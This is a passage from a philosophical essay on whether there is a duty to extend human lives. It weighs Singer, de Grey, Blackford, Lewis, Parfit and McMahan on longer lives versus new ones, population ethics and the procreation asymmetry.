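It is less clear whether respect requires us to make lives much longer. A good friend visits you in hospital but does not have to spend every evening there. Similarly, a doctor who respects her patient's life will treat his pneumonia, but perhaps she need not care whether anyone ever lives to 1,000. Han and de Magalhães appeal to life's intrinsic value partly so that a patient's moral standing cannot depend on how productive or popular he is. This is a good reason against neglecting patients for being old, but it does not show that 200 years of life are worth twice as much as 100.

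An advocate can answer that respecting a person includes caring about what happens to her, however old she is. Callahan thought that, beyond about 60, living longer does not make people more satisfied with life. De Grey replied that satisfaction only has to stay above zero, not keep rising, to justify helping someone live longer. This is a good argument that there is some reason to help, but it does not establish how strong that reason is when other people need help too.

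### What the duty can ask people to give up

Singer's principle does not apply when preventing one harm means giving up something of comparable importance. Critics say longer lives could require such a sacrifice, for example by causing overpopulation. Farrelly (2012), in *The Duty to Extend the “Biological Warranty Period” (Part 5)*, borrows the philosopher Allen Buchanan's distinction between a concern, which is one consideration against something, and an objection, which shows that it is undesirable overall. He accepts that population growth is a concern, but notes that sanitation and antibiotics also make populations larger and nobody wants to give them up. He therefore puts the burden of proof on critics to show that something as important as the health of billions of people is at risk, and that the risk is as certain as the harms of ageing.

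The comparison with antibiotics is fair, but the demand for equal certainty is too strict, because a one-in-ten chance of a harm can be as good a reason to hesitate as a certain harm one-tenth as bad. People also disagree about whose losses should come first. In *Lessons for Responsible Geroscience From the History of Longevity*, Wohns and Promislow (2025) want to prioritise the effects of ageing research on future generations, while Han and de Magalhães give priority to people already alive. Singer opposed developing an anti-ageing drug because of its effects on population.

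The money could also save other people. Schaub, in her exchange with de Grey, said she would rather give to charities fighting childhood disease and malnutrition, and would vote to spend public money on "the urgent and the doable". This objection is difficult for anyone who relies on Singer, because letting a child die to fund research could easily be a sacrifice of comparable importance.

Luczak finds a related gap in Singer's argument. A duty to prevent suffering does not entail a duty to donate to aid agencies, because people can also prevent suffering by volunteering, giving blood or campaigning for better policies. Similarly, premise 3 does not entail a duty to fight ageing in particular, because someone who gives all her spare money to malaria charities is already preventing involuntary deaths.

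De Grey uses the bomb example to argue, against people who want to deal with today's problems first, that deaths in 30 years matter as much as deaths this year. But someone can agree with that and still prefer the malaria charity because it is more likely to succeed. De Grey concedes that if a treatment were very expensive and gave people only ten or twenty more years, one could "defensibly" conclude that its social drawbacks outweighed its benefits. His own case depends on the prospect of defeating ageing altogether.

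Many scientists doubt that prospect. *“Moral obligation” or “a disaster for humanity and the planet?”* (Ginn, 2012) reports a debate in which the Oxford neuroscientist Colin Blakemore called de Grey's proposals "utterly unrealistic" because they would require defeating so many disorders. Blakemore also thought they distracted people from real medical research. If he is right, premise 4 is false for radical life extension, and the argument can support only more modest treatments.

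Campaigners have not asked for enormous sums. Farrelly (2008), in *Has the time come to take on time itself?*, describes a campaign for the US Congress to spend $3 billion a year on the biology of ageing. That was about 1 per cent of the budget of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, or roughly ten dollars per American. Suppose that spending this much for 20 years had a one-in-a-hundred chance of bringing an effective treatment a year sooner. Each year of delay means about 40 million deaths that the treatment could have postponed, so on average the programme would postpone 400,000 deaths, at $150,000 each. If the chance were one in ten, the cost would fall to $15,000 each.

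Those probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Farrelly's *Empirical Ethics and the Duty to Extend the “Biological Warranty Period”* (2014) criticises Singer for ignoring how likely harm is if we do nothing, and how likely we are to be able to prevent it. Ageing is almost certain to cause harm if we do nothing, but Blakemore and de Grey disagree about how likely we are to be able to prevent that harm.

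Research also differs from rescue in that nobody can say whom it will save. People often spend huge sums on a victim they can see when the same money would save more people they will never meet. A post on the BMJ's blog calls this tendency "indefensible". De Grey's bomb example works better here than it did for actions and omissions. A terrorist who leaves a bomb in a station does not know who will die, but that does not excuse him. Not knowing who the victims will be probably does not excuse failing to protect them either.

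But the passer-by at the pond is the only person who can help, and her help is enough. Millions of people could pay for research, and one person's donation will hardly change when a treatment arrives, so it is more natural to think of the duty as shared.

### Consent, refusal and people who accept death

Because the duty covers only involuntary death, people can release others from it. Han and de Magalhães base much of their case on autonomy, by which they mean both freedom from interference and the continuing ability to form, revise and pursue one's own plans. Ageing gradually destroys that ability. They call the present situation "forced ageing" because people go on suffering a harm that society could try to prevent, not because they think anyone is deliberately coercing or wronging old people. They also appeal to self-ownership, the idea that people have authority over their own bodies,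 but do not develop it.

If the duty depends on what the person wants, it is a duty to offer treatment and never to impose it. Han and de Magalhães say that people could decline treatment or choose to end their lives earlier. The science journalist Ronald Bailey, who took de Grey's side in the exchange, said that anyone who found hundreds of healthy years unbearable could stop taking the drugs. In *Life extension, overpopulation and the right to life*, Cutas likewise describes a right not to have meaningful life denied to us "against our will".

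Autonomy is a better argument against banning treatments than for paying for them. If your body is your own, other people need a very good reason to stop you from taking a drug that slows ageing, but it does not follow that they must pay someone to invent it. Han and de Magalhães conclude that the burden of proof now falls on "defenders of forced ageing". That seems right for people who want to stop the research. Schaub did not, and said so. Someone who only wants to spend the money elsewhere needs to show that it would do more good there, which is a much easier thing to show. (De Magalhães is chief scientific officer of a company called YouthBio Therapeutics and advises a longevity investment fund, as the paper discloses.)

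People who have come to accept death are a harder case. Replying to de Grey at 77, Callahan wrote that his baby's death had been a tragedy, but that nobody thought the same of his mother's death from cancer at 86. He expected his own death to be "an ancient story, but not a tragic one". He accepted death but had not asked to die, so it is not obvious whether such a death would be involuntary.

People who would refuse an offer of more healthy years release others from the duty to prevent their deaths. Those who have made peace with dying but would gladly take the years have not released anyone, and they are probably a much larger group. De Grey had attacked a report on ageing by the President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, as biased against longer lives. Yet Bailey quotes the Council as acknowledging that "the vast majority of us" would use effective treatments if they were cheap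 and relatively painless.

Han and de Magalhães regard the idea that death gives life meaning as a way of coping, and say that becoming reconciled to death does not justify it. De Grey makes the same point using infant mortality. He says that until 1800 at least 40 per cent of babies died before their first birthday, and that people largely took this in their stride, but that the deaths were no less tragic. The example supports Nagel's point that something can be both inevitable and bad. But it is not a reason to ignore an old man who has thought carefully about the offer of a longer life and refused it, since the case for the duty relies on respecting what people want.

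De Grey himself complicates this when he says that society rightly sees healthy people who want to die as needing help, and directs them to the Samaritans, a British charity that supports people in distress. If so, a wish to die does not settle the matter immediately. Doctors should first make sure that the refusal is informed and lasting, and that it does not come from depression or pressure from relatives, and then they should respect it. Callahan also thought that the deaths of old people benefit the young. He was free to give up his own extra years for that reason, but he could not consent for anyone else.

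### How strong a duty the premises support

Philosophers often distinguish perfect duties, such as keeping a promise, from imperfect duties, such as giving to charity. A perfect duty requires a definite act, while an imperfect duty requires people to take a goal seriously but leaves them some choice about how to pursue it and how much to do.

The premises support a perfect duty in cases like the pond, where someone wants to live and a particular person can save her with little sacrifice. A doctor has a similar duty to a patient who wants an established treatment that the health service can afford, and it is as strong when the patient is 90 as when she is 30. For ageing research, the premises support only an imperfect duty for each individual. People must do something substantial to prevent serious harm, but they may fund malaria nets instead. Societies have a firmer duty because they can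 fund research on a useful scale and pursue several goals at once, so it would be hard to justify a rich country spending nothing on understanding ageing.

A duty to "do everything possible", in the words of Cato Unbound's editors, would need at least one further premise. De Grey's claim that letting people die is as bad as killing them would be enough, if true. So would Singer's stronger principle, combined with evidence that ageing research prevents more serious harm per dollar than anything else. That evidence does not exist yet, and Luczak notes that most of Singer's opponents reject the principle.

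Taxing people to fund ageing research requires a premise about justice. Farrelly acknowledges that he has not fully defended one, though Farrelly (2010), in *Equality and the duty to retard human ageing*, argues that two leading theories of equality, by Norman Daniels and Ronald Dworkin, support anti-ageing research once suitably revised. He also argues, more simply, that anyone who thinks governments may tax people to fund research on cancer, heart disease and stroke should accept the same for research on ageing. This is probably the most persuasive argument for public funding, because most people already accept its starting point. Ageing research would then compete with cancer research on equal terms, and the money would go to whichever was expected to prevent more harm.

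## The case for new lives over longer ones

The arguments for a duty to prevent involuntary death are about people who exist. Someone can accept all these arguments and still doubt that a world of longer lives would be better, because people who live longer may take up room that new people would have filled. How much this matters depends on how much the new people's lives count, and on the total view they count in full.

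### Why it makes no difference who lives the years

The two outcomes in the pure case tie on the total view because each contains 1,000 billion equally good years. Arrhenius points out that many other theories agree, because they accept a condition he calls Neutrality: if two outcomes contain the same total welfare, and everyone in them is equally well off, then neither outcome is better, other things being equal. (He means equality within each outcome, since people in the longer-lived population have twice as much welfare each.)

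Parfit had a good argument for ignoring who gets the welfare, callous as that may seem. He imagined a woman with an illness whose child will have a permanent disability if she conceives now, but not if she waits a few months until she recovers. Nearly everyone thinks she should wait, even though waiting does not help the child she would have had now. That child will never exist, because a different egg and sperm will meet. Parfit concluded that it makes no moral difference whether the better life belongs to the same person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the simplest principle that captures this is that the best outcome is the one with the most of whatever makes life worth living.

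A small drop in the value of the added years breaks the tie between life extension and replacement. Suppose each year in the second hundred years of a long life is worth 0.99 units instead of 1. Life extension then produces 995 billion units, while replacement still produces 1,000 billion. The total view therefore favours replacement, even though the added years are excellent and five billion people lose half their possible lives.

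Richard Ngo (2018), in *Is death bad?*, imagines that every couple has exactly two children however long they live, so longer lives mean fewer people over time. He points out that death can then be good for the population as a whole, even if everyone's life remains worth living, as long as the longer lives are worse on average than the lives of the children who would have replaced them. An opponent of life extension who accepts the total view therefore only has to show that people would enjoy their third century slightly less, not that they would find it unbearable.

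But a new life also includes infancy and, usually, a final illness. Ngo cites Anders Sandberg's argument that people who lived longer would waste a smaller share of their lives on both. If a new life averages only 0.9 units a year for this reason, a year worth 0.95 added to an existing life is better than a year of a new one. Ngo thinks the answer may also depend on what makes a life good. Someone probably gets less satisfaction from a second Olympic gold medal than from the first, but may enjoy a pleasant afternoon just as much the thousandth time.

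Ngo regards death as a "moral atrocity" for the person who dies, yet finds it quite plausible that a world with more people and shorter lives would be better, even though it would contain more of these atrocities. He admits to being stuck, but the two beliefs are compatible, because the deprivation account measures what a death takes from the person who dies, while the total view also counts what somebody else gains.

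All this assumes that longer lives displace new ones. In *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging*, Kuruc and Manley expect slower ageing to give more good years to the same number of people. If they are right, the total view supports longer lives even when the added years are much worse than a young person's, as long as those years are worth living and do not make other people's lives worse.

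### Singer's drug

Peter Singer made the best-known argument of this kind in 1991. He imagined a drug that has no effect until middle age and then slows ageing, so that people live to about 150 instead of 75. In their extra decades, they are about as healthy as people in their sixties and seventies are today. They are still happy, but somewhat less so than before because life has lost some of its freshness. The world cannot support a larger population, so only half as many people can be born over the long run. Jean Kazez (2010) writes in *The Life Extension Puzzle (continued)* that the drug also keeps people fertile until 50, which makes it easier to delay having children.

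The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford put numbers on the example, which Kazez (2010) reports in *Life extension, again*:

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each life | 75 years | 150 years |
| Average happiness per year | 5 | 4.5 |
| Happiness per life | 375 | 675 |
| Number of lives | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Total happiness | 750 billion | 675 billion |

An average of 4.5 over the whole life means each year of the second half is worth 4. Everyone who takes the drug has a much better life than anyone who lives without it, but the total is a tenth lower. Singer concluded that "we should recommend against any further development of the anti-aging drug".

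The conclusion depends on the stipulated facts. If the number of lives fell by 40 per cent instead of half, the drug would produce 810 billion units and Singer would have to recommend it. In *Superlongevity and utilitarianism* (2007), the philosopher Mark Walker disputes the other main assumption. He argues that research finds the later years of life to be the happiest on average, and he sees no reason why this trend should not continue in much longer lives.

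Walker adds that the happiest people would be the most likely to take such a drug, so it could still be justified even if Singer is right that happiness declines. On Blackford's numbers, the second half of a life is 80 per cent as good as the first. Someone whose first 75 years were worth 6.25 units each would have later years worth 5 units each, the same as an average newcomer's. On the total view, then, people at least 25 per cent happier than average should get the drug and everyone else should not. A policy of giving extra years only to happier people would be hard to defend on other grounds.

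### Blackford's reply from benevolence

Blackford (2007), in *Double your life span*, accepted Singer's facts but rejected his test. He argued that it is rational to want many extra years of happy life, and that nobody need feel sorry for a person who gets them. He also argued that everyone is better off if everyone takes the drug, unlike with overfishing, where sensible individual choices leave everyone worse off. He could not see where a duty to maximise total happiness would come from if following it benefits none of the people involved.

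This argument is convincing for people who are already alive when the drug arrives. It is less convincing for later generations, because many of the people born in a world with the drug would not otherwise have existed, so the drug does not make them better off than they would have been.

Blackford's full reply, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2009, avoids this difficulty. In a 2009 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he says we should choose the more benevolent policy, the one that produces "the most fortunate lives". This test can compare the lives of different people. Lives worth 675 are more fortunate than lives worth 375, whoever lives them, so we should develop the drug.

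Blackford supports this with another thought experiment in *Bailey on the life extension debate* (2010). A benevolent but not all-powerful god can create one billion people with an average happiness of 6 out of 10, or six billion people with an average of 1.5. The second world contains more total happiness, nine billion units compared with six billion. Blackford thinks a benevolent god would create the first world, because benevolence is concern for how well lives go, not how many there are.

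Kazez shares the reaction but sides with Singer. Suppose the god must instead create either one billion people who suffer constantly or two billion people who suffer just as much. The god should obviously create one billion. That choice gives weight to the misery of people who will never exist, so it seems inconsistent to give no weight to the happiness others would have had. Blackford can answer that reducing suffering is one of several values he accepts, alongside lives going well. That answer gives the right result but does not explain why the two cases differ.

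Critics also object to the total view because it seems to oblige everyone to have as many children as possible. Kazez thinks they are mistaken. She finds it absurd to say that Paul Farmer, a doctor who had one child and saved thousands of lives in Haiti and elsewhere, should have stayed at home and had six. She accepts that the few survivors of a catastrophe might have a duty to have children, but doesn't find this counterintuitive.

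Blackford's test has its own difficulty, because if benevolence means producing the most fortunate lives, a god should prefer one person with a happiness of 6.1 to a billion people with a happiness of 6. Blackford could say that other values, such as art and complex cultures, count against such an empty world. But then he can be less sure that nothing of value is lost when the drug halves the number of people who ever live. His argument is best understood as showing that total happiness is not all that matters, which leaves open that the number of good lives matters too.

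Singer was more favourable to life extension in his 2012 Moscow Times column, *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?* He asked whether fewer, longer lives are better than more, shorter ones, and his one reason for thinking so was that people who are born know what death deprives them of, whereas those who never exist cannot know what they are missing. He concluded that even a small chance of de Grey being right makes ageing research a better bet than much better-funded areas of medicine.

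This is not quite a retraction, because de Grey hopes to give people youthful years, while the 1991 drug gave them somewhat worse ones. The total view could therefore support de Grey's research and still oppose the drug. Singer's new reason does depart from the total view, which counts a good life just as much even if nobody would have missed it. The reason is also weaker than it looks, because a baby does not know what death deprives it of either, yet few people would conclude that babies are replaceable.

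### Lewis's argument from priority to the worse off

On the total view, replacement is better only if the added years are worse. Gregory Lewis devised an argument that favours replacement even when every year is equally good. It relies on prioritarianism, the view that a unit of welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is. Lewis, in *How much life does a man need?*, an undated working paper, sets it out roughly as follows:

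1. The universe can support only a finite amount of human life.
2. We should distribute that life impersonally, giving more weight to welfare that goes to people with less of it.
3. So it is better to give a fixed amount of life in smaller parts to more people than in larger parts to fewer people whose lives are already worth living.
4. Life extension gives it in larger parts to fewer people.
5. So life extension is immoral.

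(Lewis has since come to lean tentatively in favour of life extension.)

Lewis defends premise 1 with physics. Farmland is finite, and spreading to other stars or running minds on computers would only raise the limit. This seems right, but even with a limit, one person's extra years deprive someone else of theirs only if someone else would otherwise have used the room. Lewis concedes that one person could live an extra century without displacing anyone, but argues that displacement would become unavoidable if many people did. Premise 4 therefore depends on what happens to births.

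Premise 2 combines the claims that only welfare matters, so rights and duties have no independent weight; that it does not matter which particular people exist; and that the worse off are those with less welfare over their whole lives, not those who are doing badly now. The argument depends on the last claim. If priority depended on current welfare, frail old people would have high priority and the view would favour rejuvenating them. Lewis objects that using current welfare would also require us to rank a frail person of 120 above a previously healthy child of ten when allocating scarce life-saving treatment.

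The formula for the value of an outcome is

V = G(w₁) + G(w₂) + … + G(wₙ)

where w₁ is the first person's lifetime welfare, and so on for everyone who ever lives. G always rises with welfare but rises more and more slowly. (If G were a straight line, the formula would give the total view.) Lewis doesn't choose a particular G, but the square root is a convenient example. If each year is worth one unit:

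- A life of 80 years has a value of √80, or about 8.9.
- A life of 160 years has a value of √160, or about 12.6.
- So 80 more years for someone who has already had 80 add about 3.7, while a new life of 80 years adds about 8.9.

In the pure case, replacement scores 100 billion and life extension about 71 billion.

Premise 3 follows from the arithmetic, but concern for the worse off may not support it. In the pure case, everyone under life extension has twice the lifetime welfare of anyone under replacement. Replacement still ranks higher because each new life starts at the low end of the welfare scale, where gains get the most weight. The philosopher Nils Holtug, whom Lewis quotes, accepts that prioritarianism in this sense gives priority to possible future people. Other prioritarians may reply that gains get extra weight because someone is disadvantaged, and that a person who never exists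 has no disadvantage.

The weighting also gives strange results. A new child who dies at 14 adds about 3.7, so creating her would be as good as giving an 80-year-old another 80 healthy years. Lewis admits that most people would much rather give a year of healthy life to a 20-year-old than create a baby who will die at the age of one, but under the square root, creating the baby is about nine times as good.

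Finally, the conclusion follows from 3 and 4 only if it is wrong to bring about the worse of two outcomes. Someone who rejects that claim can deny that an old woman does anything wrong by taking a medicine that keeps her alive.

### A lottery for existence

Lewis's second argument treats possible people as having something to lose. He imagines a house fire that traps a healthy 80-year-old and a sickly 20-year-old. Each would live ten more years if rescued, but you can save only one. Most people would save the 20-year-old, who has had less life. Lewis suggests that someone who has had no life has an even stronger claim.

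He develops this idea using John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. In Lewis's version, they also do not know whether they will exist. Ten possible people must decide whether to accept a treatment that would let people live for 700 years. If they reject it, all ten will live, one after another, for 70 years each. If they accept it, one will live for 700 years and the other nine will never exist. Either way, each can expect 70 years on average. Anyone who dislikes risk will prefer a certainty of 70 years to a one-in-ten chance of 700, so Lewis concludes that the ten would reject the treatment.

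It is questionable whether merely possible people can be parties to such a choice. Someone who loses an ordinary lottery goes without the prize, but nobody loses this one, because a person who is never created doesn't exist to go without anything. Broome, quoted by Arrhenius, writes that if a woman had never lived, "there would have been no her for it to be worse for".

Lewis offers two replies. The first is that never existing may be like never opening a bank account, where you have no balance but your holdings at that bank are still zero. The second imagines a guardian angel who cares only about Alice. The angel would want Alice to have a good life rather than none, which suggests that the good life is better for her. Both replies assume what they are meant to establish. The person without a bank account exists and could have used the money, and the angel can care about Alice only if there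 is an Alice to care about.

Even if possible people can take part, the result depends on whether we include them behind the veil. Suppose there are N possible people, each with the same chance of being any one of them. The welfare each can expect is the total welfare in the world divided by N. If they want as much expected welfare as possible, they will choose the largest total, in line with the total view. If they also dislike risk, their choices will roughly follow Lewis's formula. But if only people who are certain to exist are behind the veil, they will choose 700 years of life over 70. The lottery makes Lewis's view vivid but gives it little independent support, because the result depends mostly on the decision to include possible people.

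The thought experiment is also hard to imagine accurately. Readers who imagine drawing a losing ticket probably think of being condemned to die, and the fear of death is a reason to keep existing people alive.

### Logan's sprint and the best length of life

If two lives of 40 years are better than one of 80, then four lives of 20 years are better still. This logic seems to require as many people as possible to live for as short a time as possible. Lewis raises this objection himself and calls it "Logan's sprint", after *Logan's Run*, a story about a society that kills people at a certain age.

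He replies that childhood is partly an investment in later life. Love affairs, having children and appreciating art are worth far more than anything available to an infant, so someone who dies early makes the investment without getting the benefits. Behind the veil, people would rather have a one-in-twenty-billion chance of an 80-year life than be certain of living for a millisecond.

The table shows how this works if 480 years of life are available and the square root sets the weights. In the middle column, every year is worth one unit. In the last column, the first 20 years are worth nothing to the person who lives them, and each later year is worth one unit.

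| How the 480 years are divided | All years count | First 20 years count for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 48 lives of 10 years | 152 | 0 |
| 24 lives of 20 years | 107 | 0 |
| 12 lives of 40 years | 76 | 54 |
| 6 lives of 80 years | 54 | 46 |
| 3 lives of 160 years | 38 | 35 |

The shortest lives are best if every year counts, but if the first 20 years are purely an investment, with no value in themselves, the best length is 40 years. With this weighting, the best length is always twice the investment period, so 80-year lives would be best only if the first 40 years had no value in themselves.

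Lewis's reply faces a problem because real childhoods are worth a good deal to children. If each of the first 20 years were worth half a unit, dividing the 480 years into lives of a single day would rank above every option in the table, because the square root gives so much weight to the first moments of a life. Lewis can avoid this result with a weaker weighting, so his reply may succeed, but this limits how much priority he can give to the worse off.

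Lewis also expects years to lose value later in life, because people tend to do what matters most to them first. If so, even someone with no special concern for the worse off should think there is a best length of life. On the total view, when room is limited, a life should continue as long as its next year is at least as good as the average year of a new life, including childhood. After that, replacing it with a new life is better. Lewis thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the best length were the one people already live.

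Lewis estimates the best length for a life by asking himself which gambles he would take. He might give up a guaranteed 20 years for a one-in-three chance of 60. He is less willing to give up a guaranteed 40 for an even chance of 80, and he would give up a three-in-four chance of 80 for a guaranteed 60. He concludes that the best length is about 50 to 60 years, which is shorter than most lives today.

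The argument implies that doctors should save the young, but for older patients they should relieve suffering and treat longer life as an unwanted side effect. Lewis also suggests that governments might spend part of the health budget promoting smoking, alcohol and fatty food. Many readers will take these implications as evidence that a premise is wrong.

The estimate is weak. It rests on one person's attitude to risk, which he admits is subject to bias, and people may avoid a gamble because they fear losing, not because later years are worth less. The investment argument can also favour longer lives. If 20 years of growing up make the next 60 better, then a century of learning might make the following centuries better still. Lewis acknowledges that if years do not have diminishing value, the best length of life could be much longer, perhaps indefinite.

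### The repugnant conclusion

The long-standing objection to the total view is that it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, there is some much larger population that would be better, even though its members have lives "barely worth living". For example, ten billion people with a lifetime welfare of 100 have 1,000 billion units in total. A population of 1,001 billion people with a lifetime welfare of 1 has slightly more, so the total view ranks it higher. Blackford's god faces a milder version of this choice.

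Lewis's view leads to a more extreme version, which he calls "super-repugnant". With square-root weights, the ten billion excellent lives score 100 billion, so 101 billion lives with a welfare of 1 would be better. That population has lower average welfare and only about a tenth of the total welfare.

Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion because it is very hard to avoid. The Stanford entry sets out an argument of Parfit's that reaches it without assuming the total view:

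1. Begin with ten billion people who each have a welfare of 100.
2. Add another ten billion people who each have a welfare of 60, without affecting anyone else. It is hard to see how adding people with good lives could make things worse.
3. Now give all 20 billion a welfare of 85. This outcome is more equal and has a higher average than the last one, so it seems better.
4. So 20 billion people at 85 are better than ten billion at 100.

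Repeating these steps leads eventually to an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

The alternatives have problems too. The average view avoids the conclusion, but it implies that millions of lives of very slightly milder torture would be better than one life of constant torture, because the average would be higher. Theories that give less value to additional good lives, or none below some threshold, can imply that adding miserable people is better than adding happy ones. Kazez's misery argument is another reason to keep the total view, since its treatment of suffering seems right.

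Parfit suggested another way out, which is that the best things in life may be so valuable that no quantity of lesser things can make up for losing them. On this view, as lives get worse, people lose Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, until they have only "muzak and potatoes", and no number of such lives would make up for the loss. But in a long series of kinds of day, each worse than the one before by no more than a pinprick, there would have to be two neighbouring kinds where a certain number of the better days outweighed any number of the slightly worse ones. That is also difficult to believe.

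Other defenders doubt that the conclusion is as repugnant as it sounds. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has argued that many of us already live lives not far above the point at which life stops being worth living, so the huge population need not live in squalor. Kuruc and Manley note that nobody can feel a thousand times more for a thousand people than for one, and the same limitation may stop us from appreciating how much good a trillion modest lives contain. This is a reason to trust the feeling of repugnance less, though many people still have it after learning of the bias.

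Rejecting the repugnant conclusion does not settle the choice between longer lives and new ones. Nobody in Singer's example has a life barely worth living, and 75 years is long enough to enjoy the best things in life, such as Mozart's music and Venice. Someone could think that no number of drab lives is better than ten billion excellent ones, and still prefer two excellent lives of 75 years to one life of 150 that grows a little stale.

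## Why saving a life may matter more than creating one

On the total view, a good year counts the same whether it goes to a patient who would otherwise die or to somebody who would otherwise never exist. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, tests this with a choice between saving a man of 20, who will live to 80, and creating a person who will live to 60. Each option produces 60 good years, yet McMahan assumes that everyone would save the man. Explaining this preference is harder, but the explanation matters for valuing longer lives because it determines whether the preference covers only people who are alive now and how many new lives it could outweigh.

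### Making people happy and making happy people

Philosophers often approach this question through a claim about having children. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, divides the common view into two parts:

1. If a person's life would be miserable, that is a moral reason not to create her.
2. If a person's life would be worth living, that is not in itself a moral reason to create her, though there is no general reason against creating her either.

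Together these make up the procreation asymmetry. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits the philosopher Jan Narveson with first formulating it in 1967. Narveson later summarized it by saying that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The neutrality covers only the new person's own happiness. As Broome and Morton describe the intuition in *The Value of a Person*, a couple have a reason to have a child if they want one, and a reason not to if the child would use up resources that other people need.

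The claim that extending a life matters more than creating one of equal value is different from the asymmetry. Someone who thinks there is a weak reason to create happy people can accept this claim and reject the asymmetry, as McMahan now does. An advocate of longer lives can therefore do without the asymmetry, which is very hard to defend. The asymmetry is also not enough to establish the claim, since an Epicurean who thinks death harms nobody might accept it and see no more reason to extend a life than to create one. We would also need the premise that there is a reason to keep people alive.

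One natural defence of the asymmetry is a person-affecting view. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, states a strict version, on which one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one. On this view, if a happy child never exists, nobody is worse off, so the outcome is no worse. Parfit imagines that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children, so human history ends when they die. The strict view implies that this could not be a worse outcome, since the people who would have come later never exist. Parfit thought it would probably be very much worse, given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years.

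### The non-identity problem

Parfit's example of the woman who should wait before conceiving illustrates what he called the non-identity problem. An act can seem to make things worse even though everyone it seems to harm would otherwise never have existed.

The problem also arises for whole societies. Suppose a community chooses a cheap energy policy that worsens global warming. The policy slightly changes people's lives, including when they conceive, and these effects spread until an entirely different set of people is alive. Centuries later, floods and heatwaves kill many of them. The policy is not worse for them, because under the safer policy they would never have been born. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no grounds for condemning it.

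Parfit's own answer was the no-difference view, that it makes no moral difference whether bad effects are worse for anyone in particular. He supported it with a choice between two medical programmes, one of which has to close. Pregnancy testing would prevent disabilities in 1,000 children who will exist anyway. Preconception testing would cause 1,000 children without disabilities to be born instead of 1,000 different children with them. Parfit thought it did not matter which programme closed, and many people agree. McMahan adds that if pregnancy testing would help only 999 children, it seems better to close that programme, although closing it would be worse for 999 people and closing preconception testing would be worse for nobody.

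The philosopher David Boonin agrees that such choices can make things go much worse but denies that they are wrong if they are worse for no one. He compares them to not sending money that would save a distant child. Parfit replied that the comparison relies on helping being a sacrifice. A woman who could have a healthier child with no burden on herself or anyone else, and chose not to, would not have that excuse.

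### Whether coming into existence can benefit anyone

Broome's remark that there would have been "no her" for never existing to be worse for expands into a short argument:

1. If existing is better for Alice than never existing, then never existing would be worse for her.
2. Nothing can be worse for someone who never exists.
3. So existing cannot be better for Alice than never existing.

McMahan accepts this but argues that existing can still be good for her if the good in her life outweighs the bad. He calls this a noncomparative benefit. Life-saving treatment gives a comparative benefit, because the patient would be worse off without it.

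Parfit agreed, and argued that most benefits are good in themselves. Having friends is better than having none, but friendship would be good even if we never made the comparison. This is clearest with suffering. If Sam exists and suffers for 50 years, that is bad for Sam, even though there would have been no Sam to benefit from never existing. Anyone who accepts this should find it hard to deny that a happy life can be good for the person who lives it.

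(Not everyone accepts Broome's conclusion. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, holds that existing can be better for a person than never existing. Nebel, in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, tries to explain how a miserable life could be worse for someone than not existing without a happy life being better.)

So new people do gain something. But without the treatment, the patient loses years he could have had, whereas nobody loses anything if the couple never conceive.

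### McMahan's lives of 60 and 80 years

McMahan tests whether that difference matters by comparing three acts. We can choose only one. All the lives are equally good while they last, and none of the acts requires any sacrifice.

| | Newly created person | Future person | Existing person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | One person, who lives to 80 | Lives to 60 | Lives to 60 |
| Act B | A different person, who lives to 60 | Lives to 80 | Lives to 60 |
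| Act C | The same person as in act B, who lives to 60 | Lives to 60 | Lives to 80 |

The future person will exist whatever anyone does. Each act adds 20 years to the same total of 180. McMahan reports three intuitions about these acts.

- A and B seem equally good. They have the same structure as Parfit's two medical programmes.
- B and C seem equally good. They differ only in whether the person who gains 20 years is alive yet, and that seems to matter no more than how far away he lives.
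- C seems better than A. McMahan's own reaction is that it would be wrong to let someone die at 60 so that a longer-lived stranger is born instead of a shorter-lived one. He suspects many people would say the same if the existing person gained only ten years.

These cannot all be true, because if A is as good as B, and B is as good as C, then A is as good as C.

McMahan thinks the first is the easiest to give up. If we choose A, the future person will die at 60, and he can truly say that B would have given him another 20 years and been worse for nobody. McMahan calls this "a bitter thought". If we choose B, nobody can have such a thought, because the person who lives to 60 would not have existed under A.

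He therefore suggests giving noncomparative benefits less weight. If they get half weight, the extra 20 years in A count as only ten, while the extra years in B and C count as the full 20. B and C are then equally good, and both are better than A.

The discount does not apply to every benefit of being created. If we could create the same person with a life of either 60 or 80 years, the shorter life would be worse for him, so the extra years count in full. McMahan also does not apply a comparable discount to noncomparative harms. If those counted for nothing, there would be no objection to creating someone whose life was pure agony.

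If noncomparative benefits count for half, as this solution allows, then in the medical programmes case preventing 501 disabilities through pregnancy testing is better than preventing 1,000 through preconception testing. Someone who shares Parfit's reaction to the original case will find that hard to accept, and may prefer to give up the intuition about C and A instead.

### Reasons to create a life and goods that offset its harms

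McMahan distinguishes two ways in which the good things in a new life can count. Their reason-giving weight is how strongly they count in favour of creating the person, and their cancelling weight is how far they offset the bad things in the same life. He discounts only the reason-giving weight. Every life includes some pain, so if he also discounted the cancelling weight, the good things might not make up for the bad ones, and having children might usually be wrong.

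Several views differ in the weights they give:

| | Weight as a reason to create | Weight in offsetting harms |
|---|---|---|
| No-difference view, extended to extra births | Full | Full |
| McMahan | Reduced | Full |
| Procreation asymmetry | None | Full |
| Benatar | None | None |

The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always bad for a person. He holds that the absence of a benefit is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Since a person who never exists is not deprived of anything, the pleasures she would have had cannot justify the pains. Even one pain would then count against creating a person with an otherwise wonderful life, unless her existence would benefit others enough.

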